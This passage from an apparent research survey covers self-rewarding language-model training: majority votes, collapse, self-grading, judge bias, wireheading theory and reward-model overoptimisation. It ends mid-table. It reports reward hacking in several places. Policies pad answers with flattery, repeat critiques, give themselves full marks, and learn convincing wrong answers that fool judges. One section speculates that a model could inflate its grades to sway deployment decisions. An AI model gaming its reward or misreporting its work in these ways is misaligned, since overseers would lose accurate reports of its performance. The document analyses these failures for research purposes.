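It is less clear how random rewards can improve a model, since they raise each response's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping could therefore favour habits that are already common. When the researchers turned clipping off, the consistent gains disappeared.

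Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They calculate that clipping provides no useful learning signal and mainly makes the policy less varied, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. Others suspect that the test problems were in the pretraining data, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* argues. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise concludes that random rewards can switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards on Llama models, so leaked problems in Qwen's training data can't explain every case. They also cite experiments in which random rewards didn't consistently help.

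Wilson and colleagues ran all their training on a Qwen model, so the same doubt applies to its higher scores. The doubt applies less to their gradient measurements, because gradients from random rewards did not align with the ground-truth direction, while gradients from votes did, including on Llama models.

None of these experiments shows that self-made labels create a new ability. When training corrects a wrong majority answer, the correct answer becomes the most common one, but the starting model may already have given it occasionally. A harder test would use problems that the starting model never solves in a very large number of attempts. Song and colleagues found that after several rounds of self-training, models became more reliable at what they could already do, but their answers became less varied, and they were less likely to find a correct answer somewhere in a large set of attempts.

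Correct labels may help more than wrong ones. When Shao and colleagues trained a model with ground-truth rewards, it used more Python at first, then gradually less as its reasoning in plain language improved. They interpret this as a sign that the model was learning something real. In a 2026 revision of the paper, they add that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models don't necessarily mean the models became more capable.

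### What a proof of self-improvement proves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-training can overcome a poor start. In each of $T$ rounds, the model produces $n$ pairs of responses, scores each response by its log-probability, and trains on the differences. Let $F$ be the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most probable response a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Up to logarithmic factors,

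$$F\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{C/n}\;\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\Big).$$

The starting model enters only through its coverage $C$, and its influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

The proof requires that

- the reward is the log-probability of the whole response;
- the model can represent the ideal policy for each round, and training finds the best fit to the data;
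- the most probable response has a probability of at least $c$ for every prompt in every round;
- it also stays ahead of the runner-up by a log-probability margin of at least $\gamma$;
- the KL penalty is small, at most about $1/\sqrt n$.

Real training doesn't meet these conditions well. Votes and written grades are different rewards, and practical runs take a limited number of gradient steps instead of finding the best fit. The minimum probability is the greatest obstacle for long answers. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. The bound is then useful only if $n$ is well above $10^{23}$, though it is more realistic for answers of one or two tokens. Fu and colleagues also work out a version for linear softmax models, a simple class, and leave full Transformers to later work.

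Even if every condition held, the theorem would guarantee only that the model is confident, not that it is correct. A model that answers 0 to every question with complete certainty would satisfy the guarantee, although Fu and colleagues describe the process as a safeguard against collapse.

### From cancelling errors to collapse

Wilson and colleagues' results cover only the beginning of training. They measured gradients up to step 20 and ended their runs at step 26, whereas many of He and colleagues' runs collapsed after hundreds of updates. Wilson and colleagues also have no explanation for why, at step 10, ground-truth updates from different halves of the batch agreed much less with each other than before or after.

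Errors stay harmless over a long run only if they cancel between steps as well as between problems. From step 3 to step 11, the errors of different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the ground-truth gradients and 0.001 for random rewards. The sum of the errors grew as $T^{0.59}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. In the same data, the sum would have grown as $T^{0.54}$ if the errors had no consistent direction, so the real errors were already adding up slightly faster than a random walk.

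This drift alone would not cause collapse. If the cosine stayed at 0.03, the shared part would begin to dominate the total error after about 33 steps, and the error would then grow in proportion to the number of steps. But the ground-truth signal would grow in the same way and remain much larger. Collapse requires the errors to become more alike or the useful signal to weaken.

Errors become more alike when a model starts giving the same answer to unrelated questions, as Rahman and colleagues' model did when it answered 0 to everything. Every wrong vote then pushes the model in the same direction, so a larger batch no longer helps. Ding's theory of a bias shared by all problems describes how this tendency could grow from a small imbalance.

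Wilson et al. expect errors to accumulate when a model trains on the same problems repeatedly. Results from He et al. seem to contradict this, since training on small problem sets stayed stable through many repetitions, while training on large ones collapsed. A likely reason is that the model soon settles on one answer to each problem in a small set, after which that problem adds no further errors.

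## How a model can raise its score without doing the task better

Suppose a model summarises an article and then grades its own summary from 0 to 1. If it misread the article, it may overlook the mistake when it grades. Training can also teach it to write whatever earns high grades, such as a remark that the summary is complete and accurate. Because the grade is part of the model's output, the model can also learn to give every summary a 1. Only this last case is wireheading, because the model sets the grade directly instead of exploiting errors in the grading. A more accurate judge helps with the first two problems, but not with a model that can choose its own grade.

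### Honest mistakes and self-preference

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K word problems and judge its own answers without an answer key. Zhou turned off the model's usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 21%. Before training on these verdicts, the model accepted 65% of its wrong answers as correct.

Judges may also favour their own writing. Researchers usually measure this self-preference by having a model compare its answer with a better one from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that got a question wrong often can't identify the better answer either, so it will sometimes pick its own by chance, which the test counts as self-preference. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question,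 and counted only the difference in results as self-preference. When they reran four earlier studies this way, the judge's uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured effect on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

Some bias remained, and on one test it was larger in larger models. On AlpacaEval, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance of winning, but it treated other models' inferior answers the same way. The 32-billion-parameter version gave its own inferior answers only a 22.3% chance, but 11.9 points of that came from self-preference. Self-preference was 4.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter version and 9.2 points in the 14-billion-parameter version. These results cover a single model family, and a panel of three other language models determined which answers were inferior.

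When a model trains only on its own rollouts, a general preference for its own answers shouldn't matter much, because every rollout gets the same bonus and subtracting the group mean removes it. The bias does matter if the model, as judge, favours its most typical answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. If familiarity raises the grade, a written grade works partly like a certainty reward.

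*Who Judges Matters* also cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family, so replacing the judge with another model from the same family may not help. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges become biased in both directions when answers are labelled as their own or another model's.

### Training on the judge's mistakes

Zhou then trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. The model wrote four answers to each training question, and direct preference optimization made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Averaged over three runs, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

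If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the overall acceptance rate is

$$p=a\,t+(1-a)\,f.$$

The gap between acceptance and accuracy, $p-a$, can't exceed $1-a$, because only wrong answers can inflate the score. At about 20% accuracy, the gap could reach about 80 percentage points, and it reached 73.5. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its starting accuracy on a related set of problems was 84%, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The risk of an inflated score is therefore greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

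Training made the model's answers more convincing, even when they were wrong. To check that the judge hadn't just become more lenient, Zhou had the frozen starting model judge answers from before and after training. On a smaller test set, its acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 65% to 89%. The accepted wrong answers were neatly written and shorter on average than before, but their arithmetic was wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, acceptance didn't inflate and accuracy rose by three points.

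The new errors also got past judges that had played no part in the training. These figures come from one of the three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

The judge could have caught nearly all of these errors, since Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems with its reasoning on. But when told to recompute the answer and reject it if in doubt, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% of them when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. Seeing a plausible answer first evidently led the judge to accept it.

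Having the judge answer a problem before it judges a response helps only if it can solve the problem. On programming tasks, answering first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Training doesn't always lead a model to exploit such errors. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose in only three of the runs. Selection can also inflate a score without any change to the weights. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and Zhou compared the judge's approval rate with the pass rate on real tests. With one program per problem, approval exceeded the pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose among 16, the gap was 59 points, although the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

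### Flattery, padding and repetition

Some policies learn tricks that have little to do with the task. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained models to predict what a terminal, a website or another digital environment returns after an action. A separate language model, the judge, scored each prediction on five criteria. The policy began to insert praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", into its predictions and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or how much it raised the scores.

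To keep praise from raising the judge's scores, the researchers passed it only the marked prediction, required exact matches wherever the output was predictable, and took a tenth of the reward from programs that check correctness. The policy didn't grade itself here, but praise could also raise the scores a self-grading model gives.

Even a slight weakness in the judge can be enough to reinforce a useless phrase. Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers, two of which contain a phrase of self-praise, and the judge gives those two an extra 0.1 points. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, those two answers have advantages of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58. A bonus of a full point would give the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. In practice, real differences in quality would mask some of this effect. But once all eight answers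 contain the phrase, it gives none of them an advantage over the others, so the reward does not train the model to drop it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found two more tricks in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained models to choose the better of two responses and explain the choice in a critique, and they rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. They first measured this resemblance by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write far too many criticisms, because if a person makes two points, a list of 20 that includes both has perfect recall.

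Wang and colleagues switched to the F1 score, which also depends on how many of the model's points match the human's and would give that list only 0.18. Late in long training runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its critique score rose while its choices became less accurate. Repetition can raise F1 if the scorer counts every copy of a matching point, so the researchers instructed the scorer to check for repeats first.

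Fixing one exploit can lead to others. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge wrote overlong replies, repeated earlier turns word for word, and put several alternative lines of dialogue in parentheses. Adding a reward based on length led to new exploits. The original tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable judge not used in training. A better judge may thus catch crude padding more easily than the plausible errors in Zhou's experiment, though Zhou tested no judge larger than 14 billion parameters.

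Optimising a model's prompt can raise its score without improving its work, just as training its weights can. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a model's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of keywords that the judge scored highly. When the researchers tuned the judge, it had agreed with human labels on 80% of a set of 15 cases, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

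### The delusion box

In all these examples, the score depends on how a judge reads the answer, but wireheading bypasses the judge. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) traces the word to 1950s experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres instead of seeking rewards such as food.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an artificial agent with a "delusion box", a device that can replace anything the agent observes, including its reward. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because the agent can set its reward to 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent will therefore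 use the box at the latest when

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is 67% for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 and 91% for one that expects 0.9, so an agent that does well without cheating needs to be more certain that the box exists.

An agent that seeks correct predictions would also use the box, to feed itself predictable input. A language model trained on a certainty reward does something similar, without planning to, when it fills its answers with repetition. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because input it has written itself reveals nothing new about the world.

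Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to remove the incentive. They distinguish the reward that a person or program issues from the reward that the agent observes. A chess-playing agent that rewires its sensor observes a win whatever is on the board. In their proposal, the agent treats rewards as evidence about which states are valuable, and may only take actions that can lead to states $s$ in which

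$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r.$$

Here $B$ is the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$, and $C$ is the probability, according to the agent's beliefs about what is valuable, that $r$ is the state's true value. If the agent rewires its sensor to report a win, $B$ is close to 1 for the highest reward while $C$ is usually much lower, so the rule forbids the action.

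In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state with a falsified reward. Under most settings, the rule left the restricted agent only honest states to choose from. The proof covers a single action and requires the two sets of beliefs to agree whenever the sensor works properly. Ordinary training doesn't give a language model two such sets of beliefs to compare, so the rule can't be applied directly to the methods in the earlier sections.

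*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends designing the agent to assign value to states in its model of the world instead of to its observations. This requires the model to be accurate.

### Why the highest grade wins

Africa and Ting bring the argument closer to language models. Suppose one action always yields the highest reward, 1, and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ on average. Choosing the top-grade action at every step is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and no policy can earn more. Doing honest work once and then continuing in the best possible way is worth at most $r_{\text{task}}+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

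$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r_{\text{task}}.$$

If honest work earns 0.8 on average, each honest step costs the agent at least 0.2, however much it values the future.

The argument depends on the top grade being available in every situation and on no outside check correcting it. Suppose that a check catches an inflated grade with probability $q$ and replaces it with 0. An inflated grade then earns $1-q$ on average, so honest grading earns more if $q$ is greater than $1-r_{\text{task}}$. Models that are worse at the task therefore need more checking. A model that earns 0.8 honestly needs more than 20% of its grades checked, and one that earns 0.2 needs more than 80%. A harsher penalty reduces the checking needed. If a failed check instead removed all later rewards and $\gamma$ were 0.9, the required rates would be about 3% and 44%.

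The result also describes the best policy, which training may not find. Training finds it easily when a model writes its own grade, because the model only has to output a high number a few times for training to reinforce that output.

### Letting models grade themselves

To test this, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarised news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

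In the control condition, the models only answered, and the reward was an external score. In a second condition, which Africa and Ting call "honest", the models also graded their answers, but the reward was still the external score. In the self-grade condition, the prompts were the same but the reward was the model's own grade, so answering correctly did not in itself raise the reward.

When the model's own grade was the reward, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on sentiment. Llama's rewards for summaries approached 1 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Once nearly every grade is 1, the reward equals the baseline, so the model has almost nothing to learn from.

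On summaries, grades were still about 0.55 too high when they didn't affect the reward, although the excess was close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. Making the grade the reward therefore added about 0.37 to the excess on summaries, and part of that increase probably came from worse summaries rather than higher grades. The "honest" condition didn't reward the models for grading accurately, which makes the 0.55 less surprising.

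The measure of accuracy also causes a problem. Africa and Ting scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference. A good summary in different words gets a low score, and even a decent one may get only 0.2. A model that reasonably grades such a summary 0.75 therefore appears overconfident by 0.55. The absolute figures for summaries are hard to interpret as a result, but the comparison between conditions is more reliable because both use the same measure.

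Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades. Perhaps it could already do single-digit arithmetic and training on the grades didn't destroy the skill. That explanation is simpler than Africa and Ting's suggestion that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward, and only the grade earned a reward in this condition.

The experiment is small, with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and three simple tasks. Africa and Ting note that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. The setup also makes wireheading as easy as possible, since the model only has to write a number. Giving every answer full marks would not help a model in Yuan and colleagues' method, which skips prompts whose answers all get the same grade, but flattery that raises some answers' grades above others' would still be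 rewarded.

### What a model has to understand

None of the learned tricks requires a model to know that it is in training or that a judge exists. A gradient update makes whatever came before a high reward more likely, whether that was good reasoning, a flattering phrase or the number 1. The mixed results with Gemma are consistent with this, because a run can reinforce a convincing error only if it happens to produce one. Ring and Orseau's agent, by contrast, works out the advantage of the delusion box before using it.

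Rahman and colleagues saw a model always answer 0 under majority voting, which also takes no understanding. This answer always earns the full reward, as the dominance argument requires, even though the model never writes a grade.

Robots can't write their own steps-to-go forecasts, but they can affect what the cameras show. Africa and Ting mention a robot gripper from a 2017 experiment that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. They count this as ordinary reward hacking, but the robot was also interfering with the measurement, so the boundary between reward hacking and wireheading isn't sharp. A robot can find such a position by trial and error.

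Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, separated the effect of training from what models do without it. They had language models play small text games in which the visible reward differs from a hidden score for the intended task. In one game, the model's task is to water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Without any training on the game, GPT-5-mini collected an average visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. The prompt didn't explain the goal or the reward, so the model may have lacked the information to distinguish using the bucket from watering the tomatoes, even though the result looks like tampering.

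In a boat-racing game, training clearly caused the gap between the visible reward and the hidden score. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters initially scored poorly and showed no such gap. After reinforcement learning on the visible reward, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points by moving back and forth over one tile, while their hidden score stayed near zero.

Inflating a grade that doesn't affect the reward is harder to explain by gradient updates alone. Africa and Ting warn that a model that understands its situation might do this to gain people's trust, or to influence whether developers deploy it or which data they use for later training. Their experiment doesn't test this, and the inflated grades in the "honest" condition have simpler explanations. Researchers could test it directly by telling a model that its grades affect whether it is deployed,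 then comparing those grades with the ones it gives when nothing depends on them.

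## Freezing the reward predictor, updating it, and checking it from outside

If a frozen copy of the model does the grading, training can't make the grader more lenient, because it never changes the copy's weights. The model being trained can still learn to exploit mistakes the copy already makes. Updating the copy may correct those mistakes or make them worse, depending on whether the update brings in information from outside the model.

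Suppose that longer answers to some kind of question really are better, up to about 300 words, and that the reward predictor simply gives longer answers higher scores. The policy starts to write longer answers, and what happens next depends on the design:

- A frozen predictor still gives higher scores at 1,000 words, where the extra length no longer helps. Its mistake hasn't changed, but it now affects every answer.
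- An updated predictor changes along with the policy. It may adjust to long answers, but nothing in its training indicates that they have stopped getting better. If long answers become typical of the model, the mistake can grow.
- An anchored predictor also trains on tasks where a program or an answer key determines which answers are correct. If long answers do no better there, it learns to stop rewarding length, and this may carry over to questions without an answer key.

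### How far a frozen predictor can guide training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains for too long against a fixed reward model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human judges, and its scores counted as the true reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences, then optimised GPT-3 policies against these frozen predictors. The true reward first rose and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. In reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

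$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constant $\alpha$ describes the benefit of following the predictor, and $\beta$ the growing cost of its errors. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, and is back to zero at a divergence of 55. Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$. Lowering it to 0.4 in this example moves the peak to a divergence of 20 and raises it to 1.79.

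Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall on extrapolation, because the policy moves towards answers unlike those the predictor was trained on. Pan and colleagues add that even a small rewording creates a sequence the reward model has probably never processed, so its score can change a lot when the meaning doesn't. Random errors in the predictor can't easily explain the fall, because under simple assumptions about the noise, choosing answers with higher scores still raises the true reward, though by less than the scores suggest.

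Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't exploit the predictor sooner. But the researchers warned that their curves might not hold for models that can manipulate the reward deliberately, and current models are far more capable than GPT-3.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO.

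The 2022 curves don't give a clear rule for how much optimisation a given amount of labelled data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that training allows, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality between responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit has two parts because a policy that stays close to the starting model can't become much more selective, and because $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the predictor's errors.

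More data raises the limit slowly. If every response were relevant to every prompt, 10,000 comparisons would support a divergence of about 9.9 and a gain of up to 4.5 times $\sigma$. A million comparisons, a hundred times as many, would support a divergence of 14.5 and a gain of up to 5.4 times $\sigma$, which is only 21% larger.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. They trained predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by that model. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. However, they optimised by picking the best of many responses or by reweighting the policy's probabilities. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further for a similar gain, so these limits on divergence don't apply directly to reinforcement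 learning.

Without any comparisons, the formula gives a gain of zero. This doesn't contradict the gains from self-predicted rewards, because the theorem assumes that the starting policy contains no information about which responses are better, and a pretrained model does contain such information. Neither study tested how far a policy can safely move on that information alone.

Ghasemipour and colleagues used the frozen design for their robots, and success could still fall after its peak. Developers can reduce this risk by looking for mistakes before they freeze the predictor. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward on counterexamples, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles earlier cases correctly, and then keeps the reward fixed during use. This removes mistakes that developers can anticipate, but the policy may find others.

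### Updating the predictor with and without new information

An updated predictor has the advantage of being trained on the policy's current behaviour. Wilson and colleagues found that old majority votes soon lose much of their value as labels, while fresh votes stay useful for longer.

Gao and colleagues calculated how much regular retraining could help. Suppose developers collect new human judgements at $k$ equally spaced points on the way to distance $d$, and train a new reward model each time. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, the true reward at the end is higher by

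$$\beta\,d\ln k.$$

In the example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a single reward model leaves the policy with no gain at a divergence of 55. Four reward models, each covering a quarter of the distance, would give a gain of 5.1. Both gains are calculated rather than measured, and the formula must break down when the steps become very small.

The benefit of updating the reward predictor depends on the new judgements. If the predictor learns only from its own scores, it gets fresh examples of the policy's behaviour but no information about which ones are good. Its old mistakes then carry over into the new labels.

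A predictor can also remain accurate but stop being useful, because a grading criterion that gives every attempt the same result can't guide the policy. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) replaces such criteria each round. It gives a language model reports of failed and successful runs and asks for criteria that distinguish them. The new criteria are only as reliable as the success and failure labels, so this method also needs an accurate measure of success.

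The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EvoRubrics, which trains the policy jointly with the model that writes the grading criteria. Rubric ARM instead alternates between training the model that writes the criteria and training the judge that applies them.

### Learning to judge from tasks with known outcomes

Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, learns open-ended tasks such as creative writing from its own judgements. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how its developers anchor those judgements to tasks with known outcomes:

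1. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to judge responses from examples of people's preferences.
2. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics and programming, where answer keys and tests determine the reward. These attempts also provide training data for the critic, the model in its role as judge.
3. On open-ended tasks, the policy writes several responses. The critic compares them in pairs using written criteria, some of which are there to prevent reward hacking, and its ranking determines the reward.
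4. As the policy changes, new attempts at the checkable tasks keep updating the critic.

The developers assume that what the critic learns from checkable tasks also improves its judgement on the others. This is plausible for general mistakes, such as accepting a confident tone as evidence of correctness, but less so for qualities that mathematics and programming don't involve, such as whether a story is moving. The description of the method doesn't compare the updated critic with a fixed one, so it's unclear how much the anchor helps.

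Mathematical proofs are a more direct test, because experts can check them even when there is no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with 17,503 problems and had experts score a sample of the model's proofs. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with minor gaps 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then trained a verifier model to describe the flaws in a proof and predict its score. The verifier's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ was the expert's score and $s'$ the predicted score.

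The verifier could still earn this reward by predicting the correct score for a bad proof while inventing the flaws that justified it. The researchers had experts score the verifier's explanations as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. Including the meta-verifier's score in the reward raised the average quality of the explanations, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

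The model that wrote the proofs tended to declare them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues therefore rewarded it for both the proof and an accurate assessment of it:

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here $s = R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the model's own score for its proof, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of its explanation. Another factor checks the format. The table gives the highest possible reward in five cases.

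| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any given proof, the model gets the most reward by agreeing with the verifier, whereas in Africa and Ting's self-grade condition, claiming full marks always earned the full reward.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labels. To automate the labelling, the researchers had the verifier analyse each proof several times and the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. A proof got a low score if enough analyses confirmed its flaws, and a score of 1 if no analysis found a genuine flaw. In the last two rounds of training, these labels completely replaced the experts' labels.

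Repeated analysis helps if each attempt has some chance of finding the error. If that chance is 5% and the attempts are independent, 64 analyses all miss the error only 4% of the time. But if the verifier can't detect a certain kind of error at all, more analyses don't help, and the flawed proof enters the training data with the top score. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

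They also had experts assess the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. So the automated labelling didn't prevent the model from producing proofs that experts accepted. For these results, the model started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

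### When checking is easier than solving

A model can sometimes check an answer reliably even if it couldn't easily find one. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3, 7 and 8 can make 50 as $7\times8-2\times3$. Four numbers allow up to 7,680 combinations of order, operations and brackets, but checking a proposed solution takes only three calculations and a check that each number appears once.

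The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. Each model proposed a solution, then judged in a separate step whether it was correct, and this judgment became the reward. Both models reached higher accuracy with this reward than with a certainty reward based on the average log-probability of their tokens.

Reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that got the same reward a correct check would have given, fell at around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. He and colleagues think that the policy began to exploit the verifier but then learned to solve the puzzles. A reward accuracy just above 0.5 isn't strong evidence of good checking, because a verifier that accepted everything would score 0.6 if 60% of the solutions were correct. The rising true reward is better evidence that the verdicts were useful.

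The ability to follow instructions made a large difference. The instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model started at more than 60% accuracy, above the base model's final result, and improved to more than 80%. It learned with either of two checking prompts, whereas the base model learned with only one. The prompt that worked for both models told the model not to look for a solution of its own and to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression. The other only listed the conditions to check.

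He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward, because the rules of arithmetic determine the correct verdict. But the model still produces the verdict and can get it wrong. For Countdown, a short program can do the same check without errors, so a developer wouldn't normally need the model to do it. The experiment is useful mainly as a test of whether a model can learn from its own checks.

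Some other tasks also have quick checks. A program can test a proposed integral numerically, and the proof checker Lean can verify a formal proof in seconds. For many questions, though, checking takes about as much knowledge as answering, as Song and colleagues found with trivia. To verify the answer to a word problem, a model usually has to solve the problem again, and Zhou's model accepted most of its wrong answers when it checked them without doing so. No short procedure determines the quality of an essay. Self-verification on these tasks depends on the same knowledge that produced the answer, so success on number puzzles is weak evidence that it will work on them.

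### Using collapse to compare models

Some models can be trained on their own majority votes for longer than others before they collapse. He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. They train the model with the majority-vote reward and record the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Models that collapse later should gain more.

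Reward accuracy can fall this low only if the model gives nearly the same wrong answer every time. If 40% of the rollouts give a wrong majority answer and the other 60% give various other wrong answers, those 60% correctly get a reward of 0, so reward accuracy is 0.6 even though every answer is wrong. If all the rollouts give the same wrong answer, they all incorrectly get a reward of 1, and reward accuracy is 0. The Model Collapse Step therefore marks the end of a collapse, when it is too late to save the run.

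He and colleagues compared seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families and also measured how much each one's accuracy on AIME 2024 improved after one pass through about 17,000 problems with an answer key. Models that collapsed later generally improved more. The collapse step predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rate in 256 attempts and in one. The alternative works poorly for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses 256 times will almost certainly pick the right option at least once.

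The researchers describe the correlation as strong but don't give a coefficient. With settings that speed up collapse, three models lasted 14 to 22 steps and the other four lasted 112 to 195. A difference between these two groups could produce a strong correlation even if the test couldn't rank the models within each group. A later collapse also doesn't mean a model is more capable overall. In other runs, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable longer than the 4-billion-parameter version.

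The test uses fewer tokens than ordinary training. Collapsing all seven models took 662 steps, or an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them with the answer key. The estimate assumes 32 problems per step, but the paper lists 64 as its default. With 64, the test would use twice as many tokens, and the saving would fall from more than four-fifths to a little under two-thirds.

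He and colleagues also say that the test needs no correct answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing the model's rewards with those from an answer key, so someone has to supply the answers to at least some of the training problems. A sudden rise in agreement among the model's answers might substitute for reward accuracy, but the answers can also agree because the model has learned the correct ones.

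### Detecting a reward that no longer tracks performance

A developer needs several measurements during training, because each one can miss certain failures.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Limitation |
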